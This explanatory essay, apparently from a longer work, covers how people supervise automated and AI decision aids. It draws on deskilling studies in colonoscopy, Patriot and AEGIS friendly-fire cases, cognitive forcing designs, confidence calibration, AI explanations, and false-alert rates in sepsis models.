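A nurse who has stopped checking an automated score can start again. But if she has lost the ability to tell a sick patient from a healthy one without the score, deciding to be careful will not help her. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to cause this loss of skill, which is the more serious problem.

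Her argument is roughly as follows. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it can't cope. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the machine has removed the chances to use them. The machine also fails mostly in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more than ordinary skill when least practised. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives the operator even less practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

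Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand before, but their successors have not. The Allegheny County hotline workers who caught faulty risk scores belonged to that first generation. Kahn and colleagues recount that critics raised a similar concern after Air France 447 crashed in 2009: pilots who rarely take control in difficult conditions may do it badly when they must.

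The argument depends on how fast a skill fades and whether anyone will need it when the machine fails. Neither question has a general answer, and until recently there was little direct evidence on either for AI tools.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

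Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 of these procedures before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association between the introduction of AI and lower detection remained after adjustment for other factors.

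Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, was more cautious and warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

His caution is reasonable, because the study compared two periods and nobody assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI exposure. The patients, season or workload may have differed between the periods. Random assignment reduces this worry. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the system, they assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI at random, so doctors could not skew the unaided group by saving the AI for difficult patients.

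The Hospitalist also reports that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, though it would not explain why the overall rate fell.

Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have changed how they search, for example by waiting for the system to mark something. If so, the problem would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, and probably easier to reverse.

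A smaller study found the opposite effect in beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared endoscopists trained with AI detection to others trained conventionally, and the AI-trained group later had better quality measures. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so the talents of one or two could account for the result. Still, beginners could plausibly learn from a system that keeps pointing at adenomas, while experts gain little new knowledge from it and lose some of their routine. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, have since tested both effects in a prospective trial of endoscopists with different levels of experience, which deserves more weight than either retrospective study because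 of its design.

Outside medicine, researchers have begun to distinguish how well people do with AI from how well they do afterwards. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, a news digest, describes a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or manipulated. A chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. By the fourth week they did 15.3% worse on new items without help, yet about a quarter believed their skills had improved. Because the study was small and the 15.3% comes from a brief summary, the direction of the result is more informative than its exact size.

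In a chess experiment described by INSEAD Knowledge, learners who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than half as much as learners whose system regulated the help. Those with unrestricted access knew they were relying on the AI too much, but still used it more as time went on.

### Skills that are worth giving up

People have always let machines take over skills, often rightly. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The computer sets the right angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot must stay "out of the loop" but watch the launch closely.

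The Navy does not want the pilot to fly those few seconds by hand, so it loses little if she cannot do it well. An endoscopist still needs to be able to find adenomas herself, because the AI will miss some and no one else in the room can find them. She may also have to work when the system is down.

Users who lose a skill to automation can still check the machine's work if checking takes a different skill. Someone who has forgotten long division can still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too big, because a rough estimate is enough. But to notice that an AI has missed an adenoma, a doctor has to be able to see the adenoma herself. If she loses that skill, she can't catch what the system misses, even if she is still assigned to supervise it.

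### Patriot and AEGIS

Organisations also teach habits of reliance, sometimes on purpose. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS because their functions are so alike. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. In both, the crew can identify each radar contact by hand, let the system identify it, let the system pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless a person stops it.

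Army guidance from 2002 made automatic fire the default for Patriot, with good reason, since a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. But critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which probably raised the Army's confidence in it, much as months of correct scores raise a nurse's. According to an assessment that Kahn and colleagues quote, operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

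The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to confirm the engagement. A person confirmed it after the system had misidentified the contact. This step gave little protection because the crews had learned to approve engagements.

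The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that the board found a series of failures by people and machines, and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission. Drill was therefore one of several causes.

The Navy's procedures involved more people and encouraged more doubt about the equipment. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work on identifying a contact, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identity might be faulty, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not answer.

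The Navy's approach did not prevent the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had attacked another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

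Kahn and colleagues treat the disaster as bias against automation. But the crew misread the system's answer under extreme stress and do not seem to have considered and rejected it, so the case is better evidence of the effects of pressure than of a habit of distrust. The manual is also weak evidence of what this crew had learned, because it dates from three years after the airliner was destroyed and may reflect lessons from the disaster. It told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact had not answered correctly, so even a crew that doubted its equipment could be quick to fire.

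A few incidents in different wars can't show which service has the safer habits, because nobody has counted how often each system encountered a friendly or civilian aircraft without harming it. Employers can still take a practical warning from the Patriot case about approval steps. For example, requiring a nurse to confirm every score does little good if the hospital's training and targets teach her to press "confirm".

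### Countermeasures

Unaided practice is the obvious answer to Bainbridge's problem. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested short spells of manual practice. Participants did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, then returned to doing all three by hand, and repeated the cycle four times. They did not perform significantly worse when they returned to manual control. Only six people had each task automated, so the experiment could have missed a small loss, and the researchers did not establish what would happen after much longer automated spells.

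The Polish endoscopists are a less encouraging case. After the AI system arrived, they each still did an average of about 34 colonoscopies without it over three months. That is more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, but their detection rate still fell. One possible reason is that practice teaches little without feedback, and an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually never finds out.

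A hospital could give a nurse feedback by adding fictional patients with wrong scores to her queue and telling her at once whether she caught each error. It would remove the fictional patients before anyone acted on them. The best support for this idea is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which participants who had a bonus and immediate feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers.

In the 1992 results, a constant seven missed faults every ten minutes did not keep people alert, but a rate that rose and fell did. This suggests that a hospital would do better to plant no errors for a while and then several in one shift than to plant one every day. These studies did not test whether the finding, which comes from ten-minute blocks, holds over weeks of work.

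The case for rotation is more indirect. People caught nearly everything when watching the gauges was their only job, so an employer could have one person do nothing but check for half an hour and then hand the task to somebody else. However, the experimental sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and the researchers did not swap people between roles or measure how long a person who only checks stays alert.

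Designers can share some of this work. The chess experiment favours systems that regulate their own help, and Spatola's results favour assistants that support a person's own reasoning. He recommends that public agencies test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure, not only when they first receive it.

All of these measures take time, so they immediately worsen the output figures that improve when a worker over-trusts the system. To see the benefit, an employer also has to count the errors that get through, for instance by asking a second person to recheck a random sample of finished work in full. If 2% of drafts contain a missed error, a sample of 500 would include about ten such drafts, which is enough to notice a fivefold increase but far too few to detect a slow decline in any one person's checking.

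## How the interface presents a recommendation

A hospital can change how its nurses use a triage tool by redesigning the screen, without retraining them. For the man with stomach pain, the screen might show "urgent" as soon as the nurse opens his record, or only after she has entered her own rating. It might add a percentage, a reason, or a box where she can type questions. The nurse may decide differently depending on the version, even though the model is the same.

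### Asking for the user's answer first

One remedy for people's tendency to anchor on advice is to ask for their own answer before showing them the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this remedy and two others, calling all three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think.

The analysis covered 199 American adults, recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals. They were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others immediately saw its suggestion and a short explanation. The forcing designs showed the same material only after the participant had answered, only on request, or after a 30-second wait.

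| Design | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% (same questions) | – |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient three times as often as those who saw the advice immediately. They still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people pause, but not any particular way of doing it.

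The forcing designs barely changed accuracy over all the questions, so they must have lowered it when the AI was right. The table implies a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions. This 5-point loss and the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong cancel out if the AI is wrong about one time in five. If it errs less often and people react in the same way, forcing designs lower overall accuracy. These rough figures suggest that a very accurate tool should require extra thought only in doubtful cases.

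### Who gains from friction, and who likes it

Buçinca and colleagues worried that extra effort would mainly help people who enjoy thinking. They measured this trait, known as need for cognition, with a short questionnaire and split the participants at the median.

They concluded that the forcing designs mostly helped the half who enjoyed thinking more. Their figures support this only in part. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in that half, and from 9% to 26% in the other. The gap was clearer on a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement. On that measure, the first half rose from 2% to 11%, while the other half's rise from 3% to 6% could be chance.

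The half of participants who gained more from the forcing designs also liked them less. On a five-point scale, their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56, and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The other half's ratings did not change significantly. Across all participants, those who trusted and liked the system least tended to do best when it was wrong. If an employer lets staff vote on a new interface, they may therefore choose the one with which they miss the most AI errors.

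Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested friction in generative AI, where a person often has to approve a plan before the AI carries it out. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the five. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

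People who answered the assumption questions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful. Answering both kinds of question was no better than answering the assumption questions alone.

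Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumption questions, but their evidence is weak. In their raw results, the group that received these questions gave the most accurate feedback. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the same group had about half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with the group that received no questions. They treat the two results as consistent, so one of them may contain a reporting error. The assumption and what-if questions also differed in how specific they were, as well as in the kind of thinking they called for. GPT-4o wrote assumption questions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a template, and specific questions may work better than generic ones.

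### Confidence and calibration

A tool can show its confidence in a recommendation, usually as a percentage. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the cases marked 80% turn out to be right. A hospital could test its triage tool's calibration by checking, for example, 1,000 past ratings.

| Confidence on the screen | Patients | Rating was right | Actual accuracy |
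|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The tool is overconfident in its two upper groups. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each one by its share of the patients:

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 percentage points

A nurse who knows that she is right about 90% of the time with patients like these would sensibly defer to a tool that is right 95% of the time, but not to one that is right 85% of the time.

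The hospital can leave the model unchanged and correct the display, showing 85% wherever the tool now shows 95%, and 70% wherever it shows 80%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made a similar correction in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in experiments with online workers. Their language model's confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so they used isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores to match past results while keeping them in the same order.

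Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful for deciding which recommendations to check. A tool that is right 75% of the time and shows "75%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but the score is the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The scores were more useful in a study by Bansal and colleagues, where workers had to label 50 beer reviews as positive or negative. The AI made eight mistakes, seven of them in the half of the reviews where it was less confident.

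Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence labelled 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. They also did better than people or the AI alone on book reviews and on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. This is one of the clearer cases of people and an AI doing better together than either did alone. But no group saw the AI's answers without a confidence score, so the score's contribution is unknown. In the meal experiment, one version of the immediate advice stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and this made no significant difference.

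A small choice in the display can undo careful calibration. For the LSAT questions, which had four possible answers, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the model's confidence in the top two so that the two figures added up to 100%. An answer with 40% confidence and a runner-up at 20% therefore appears on screen as 67%.

A tool can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group of patients, as it might be for infants if the hospital checked it only on adults. HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* therefore recommends that the screen show, along with a percentage, how reliable the underlying data or sensors are and how well the system can handle the current situation. A rating that the tool calculated without a temperature reading would then look different from a complete one.

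In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried that AI would present wrong answers with apparent confidence. A consultant surgeon said that signs such as a hesitant voice usually reveal a junior doctor's mistakes, but that an AI may give no such signs.

### Do explanations protect users from wrong advice?

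An explanation should help people notice a bad recommendation, because the reason given for it should also be bad. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal and colleagues point out that in those studies the AI alone did better than people working with it. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have looked like an improvement.

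A study removed the AI's advantage in accuracy by choosing questions on which it was about as accurate as people. One version of the screen highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. For LSAT questions, the explanation was a short written argument.

None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people scored 88% with the AI's answer explained and 89% with only its confidence. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they hurt accuracy on beer reviews and the LSAT but not on book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves. Even explanations that one of the researchers prepared by hand did not significantly improve accuracy.

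Explanations protected hospital clinicians no better than they protected the online workers. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

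*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports a series of maze experiments in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall if the suggested exit was wrong.

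When people solved mazes with AI advice, highlighting the suggested path made no clear difference to how often they followed wrong advice on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighting led them to follow wrong advice less often. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, probably because following them took about as much work as solving the maze. In a further test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed the wrong advice. With so few people, the true rate of following it could be several per cent.

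Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by costs and benefits. In a simplified version of their argument, *a* is the machine's accuracy, *V* is the effort that a user would spend to avoid one error, and *c* is the effort of checking one answer. If a check always reveals an error, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*) × *V* > *c*

An explanation helps if it lowers *c*, the effort of checking the AI's advice, below the expected gain from checking. On an easy maze, *c* is already small. A larger reward, *V*, raises the expected gain, and participants did follow wrong advice less often when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the 50-cent reward justifies up to 10 cents' worth of effort per check, while the one-cent reward justifies a fifth of a cent.

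The formula also accounts for much of the disagreement. Highlighted words do not show whether a beer review is positive overall, so the reader still has to read the review. But anyone can see whether a highlighted path crosses a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer had such a visible flaw. Errors in real systems are seldom so easy to see. A written argument can be fluent and still support the wrong answer, as the LSAT arguments did whenever the AI was wrong, and a biased model's reasons may look sensible to a doctor who can't see the bias.

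Research since then mostly supports the sceptics, at least for medical images. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a map of the pixels that influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

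A study's design can also determine its result in advance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, a limit that its authors acknowledge. It could therefore show that explanations help people accept good advice, but not whether they help people reject bad advice.

Some designers now present the AI's output as information to reason with, rather than an answer to accept or reject. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied treatment for sepsis, where experts often disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure. In one prototype, the doctor selects a plan, and the screen shows the patient's predicted risk of needing a further drug under that plan and how often doctors chose the plan for similar patients. Twenty-five physicians thought aloud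 while using several such screens. Different kinds of information affected their reasoning in different ways, such as by resolving a contradiction or bringing an alternative to mind. Their comments show how they used the information, but a think-aloud study of this size can't show that patients would do better.

### The cost of saying no

Many screens make it easier to accept a recommendation than to refuse it, because accepting takes one click while refusing opens a form. A hospital may want the form for good reasons, such as learning why staff disagree with the tool.

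The cost-benefit argument suggests that the form also affects cases in which nobody fills it in. If refusing takes *r* more effort than accepting, catching an error is worth only *V* − *r* to the user, so checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*) × (*V* − *r*) > *c*

Suppose that the tool is right 95% of the time and that a nurse would spend 10 minutes to prevent one wrong rating. Checking a rating is then worth up to 30 seconds of her time. If she has to fill in a four-minute form to override a wrong rating, a check is worth only 18 seconds. If a proper check takes 25 seconds, the form makes it sensible for her to stop checking.

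People will probably accept more recommendations when refusing takes more effort than accepting, but no experiment described here has varied that effort. Evidence from the Allegheny County hotline is consistent with this prediction. Workers there needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case and were poor at discounting scores that were too high, though other causes could explain that too. A hospital that wants to know why nurses refuse recommendations could ask them to tap a reason on a short list, then phone a sample of them later. It could also ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances, so that accepting is not always easier.

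### Conversation or dashboard

Sivaraman's prototypes put several pieces of information on one screen, whereas a chatbot gives them one at a time in answer to questions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* randomly assigned 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries to use either a dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The dashboard group read charts and applied filters, while the chatbot group asked questions about the same factory data. Both groups did three tasks of increasing difficulty, the easiest of which was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

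| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Managers were clearly faster with the chatbot on the easiest task. Their lead in accuracy on that task held in one of the paper's analyses but not in another, and the differences on the harder tasks could be due to chance. Managers found every task less demanding with the chatbot, but this advantage was less than half as large on the hardest task as on the easiest.

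A likely reason is that a dashboard keeps all the figures in view, so a manager can compare them at a glance. In a conversation, she has to remember earlier answers or scroll back, and she can't see the data behind them. But everyone did the hardest task last, after the dashboard group had practised on two others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of practice.

Although the chatbot took less effort to use, managers were no more willing to base a decision on it alone than on the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot after checking its answer with another tool. The paper recommends combining the two, with conversation for quick access and a visible overview for checking. Both systems used accurate data and the researchers did not plant errors, so the experiment does not show which system would better help people notice a wrong answer.

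### Adapting the screen to the user

Managers with little confidence in their data skills may need a different interface from their colleagues. In the same experiment, these managers were about 12 points more accurate with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the others did about equally well with both. This finding is tentative because the planned comparison between the most and least skilled groups was not significant.

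Others have more directly proposed adapting the interface to the user. HFES wants explanations to account for a user's expertise and how much attention she can spare. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter friction for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Such a system must identify the kind of user it has, and years of experience are a poor guide, as the radiologists' results showed. It could infer skill from behaviour, but if it counts agreement with its own advice as a sign of skill, it will classify a nurse who accepts every recommendation as an expert.

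None of these studies measured the harm from a wrong guess, but the invented novice and expert from the joint-accuracy formula illustrate it. Suppose the interface gives novices firm advice immediately and gives experts advice only if they ask. If it classifies the novice as an expert and she never asks, her accuracy falls from 80.4% to 60%. If it classifies the expert as a novice and the firm advice makes her as compliant as a novice, her accuracy falls from 91.4% to 84.6%, below the 90% she achieves alone.

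On average, the novice loses more. But on the questions where the machine is wrong, the expert's accuracy drops from 81% to 27%, and the hospital can no longer rely on the person most likely to catch the mistakes. If the system treats an expert as a novice, it may also get little evidence of its error, because she has fewer chances to show her skill.

Adapting the screen to the case is probably safer, because the hospital can measure how often the tool is right in each kind of case. Bansal and colleagues tested this by showing the argument for the opposite answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, partly because disagreeing helped only when their own answer was right. Users can make further adjustments themselves if every screen keeps the same layout and lets them open more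 detail.

### One triage screen, before and after

Suppose the hospital's current screen opens with a red box reading "URGENT, 95% confident". Below the box, the screen shows a paragraph listing 12 factors, a large "Accept" button and a small link to the refusal form. The table shows a redesign that uses the same model.

| Part of the screen | Before | After | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Rating appears at once for every patient | Nurse enters her rating first when the tool's true accuracy is 70% or less | Buçinca and colleagues: forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but no particular order stood out |
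| Confidence | "95%" | "Right in about 85 of 100 cases like this", with a note of any missing readings | Bansal and colleagues: the AI's mistakes clustered where its confidence was low; HFES recommends showing the quality of the data |
| Explanation | Paragraph listing 12 factors | "Pulse 84 at 11:00, 118 at 14:00", linked to the record | Vasconcelos and colleagues: explanations helped when they made checking easy, though only in mazes |
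| Response | One click to accept, a form to refuse | Two equal buttons, and a one-tap reason for refusing | The cost-benefit argument, which no experiment here has tested for refusals |
| Questions | None | A box for simple questions, with the patient's charts still in view | *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*: the chatbot was faster only on the easiest task |

The 70% limit follows from the earlier estimate that forcing designs are worth using only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. In the calibration example, the tool is wrong for 15% of patients in the half with its most confident ratings and 34% in the other half. If 200 people arrive in a day, the nurses would rate the 100 with less confident ratings before seeing the advice. At 10 seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes.

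Based on the gains and losses in the meal experiment, those 17 minutes would produce about three more correct ratings a day. Asking for the nurse's rating on the other 100 patients would take another 17 minutes and lose about one correct rating a day. These estimates treat all errors as equal, but sending home a patient with sepsis is far worse than seeing someone with indigestion too soon. They also assume that nurses with patients respond as online volunteers did to photographs of meals. The hospital should compare the two screens on its own patients before it chooses one.

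## Alerts, automation modes and taking back control

Some systems help a person make a decision, as a triage screen helps a nurse. Others monitor or act on their own, and a person has to step in only when something goes wrong. Hospital software may continuously recalculate every patient's risk of sepsis and alert a nurse when the risk is too high. An autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilots monitor it. The person supervising such a system is busy with other work most of the time, so she needs it to get her attention at the right moments and quickly show her what is happening.

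### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The share of alerts that are true depends on three numbers. Sensitivity (*s*) is the share of real events that set off an alert, specificity (*c*) is the share of cases without an event that set off no alert, and prevalence (*p*) is the share of all cases in which the event occurs.

Suppose that 1% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, and that its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of 10,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alerts. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are true, or about 15%. In general:

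share of alerts that are true = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

The hospital's false alerts outnumber its true ones because it has so many healthy patients that even a small error rate among them produces a lot of alerts. A buyer who reads "90% sensitive and 95% specific" in a brochure could easily expect nine alerts in ten to be right. The table shows what happens when the hospital improves one number at a time.

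| Change, per 10,000 patients | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| The software watches only wards where 10% develop sepsis | 900 | 450 | 67% |

When an event is rare, reducing false alarms among healthy patients greatly increases the share of alerts that are correct, while catching every case barely changes it. Monitoring a group in which the event is more common also greatly increases that share, and doesn't require a better model.

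### Sepsis alerts in four health systems

Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. Epic released the second version in 2022, after outside researchers had found the first one inaccurate. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

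| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Flagged visits that were true | Alerts per case found within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The formula reproduces the fourth column to within two percentage points. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of Michigan's flags were correct because the model flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth.

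The last column looks much worse than the one before it because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so a single patient without sepsis can set off many false alerts during one stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap elsewhere. In that study, 14.5% of flagged hospital stays were true positives, close to the invented example, but only about 4% of the individual predictions above the threshold were, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A manager who reads only the first figure will underestimate how many false alerts nurses receive. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them accurate.

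The absence of an alert is not very reassuring either. At this threshold, 40% of the tested cases had no timely alert. The test also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of the total.

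When the model did catch a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. The study was not designed to measure whether this earlier detection helped patients.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false or unimportant alerts tend to stop responding to alerts, including true ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of the sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have worked less well on patients with a new disease, or that the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for the available staff.

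An accurate alert can be useless if the nurse or doctor already knows what it reports. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians said that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely gave them new information. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

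An override rate of 87% isn't clear evidence of alert fatigue. A nurse who overrides 87% of the 585 alerts in the invented example acts on 76. Those 76 could all be real cases of sepsis, which would make her an excellent judge. If she picks them at random, they include only about 12 of the 90 real cases. The override rate is the same either way, so, like an acceptance rate, it doesn't measure how well she judges the alerts.

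The argument about whether checking is worth the time applies to alerts too. Suppose that a nurse would willingly spend an hour to catch one case of sepsis early. In a hospital where 15% of alerts are true, each alert is worth up to nine minutes of her time, but in one where 4% are true, each is worth less than two and a half. If a proper examination takes five minutes, she would be right to respond to every alert in the first hospital and to skip most in the second, even if she were told to be more vigilant.

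The hospital can change it by interrupting people less often. The same review describes a large medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted the new version better. Wong and colleagues suggest using a flag to put a patient on a watch list, where one in every four to eight flags over the whole stay would be true. A team can review the list at a set time, so a false flag takes up a minute of a meeting instead of interrupting someone at the bedside.

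### Losing track of the mode

An alert is designed to get a person's attention, but a machine can also change modes without the person noticing. With older devices, mode errors were mostly the user's own slips, such as typing a command while a word processor was in text-entry mode. Modern automation can switch modes by itself, for instance to keep an aircraft within safe limits.

Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that systems with many modes demand more of their users, who must choose the right mode, know how the system behaves in each one, and keep track of which is active. Their evidence came from the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route. In the early 1990s it gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

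The researchers first surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Only about 15% of the pilots who received the survey answered it, and those with something to report may have been more likely to reply. Their reports are still informative, and 28 of them described mode changes that nobody in the cockpit had ordered.

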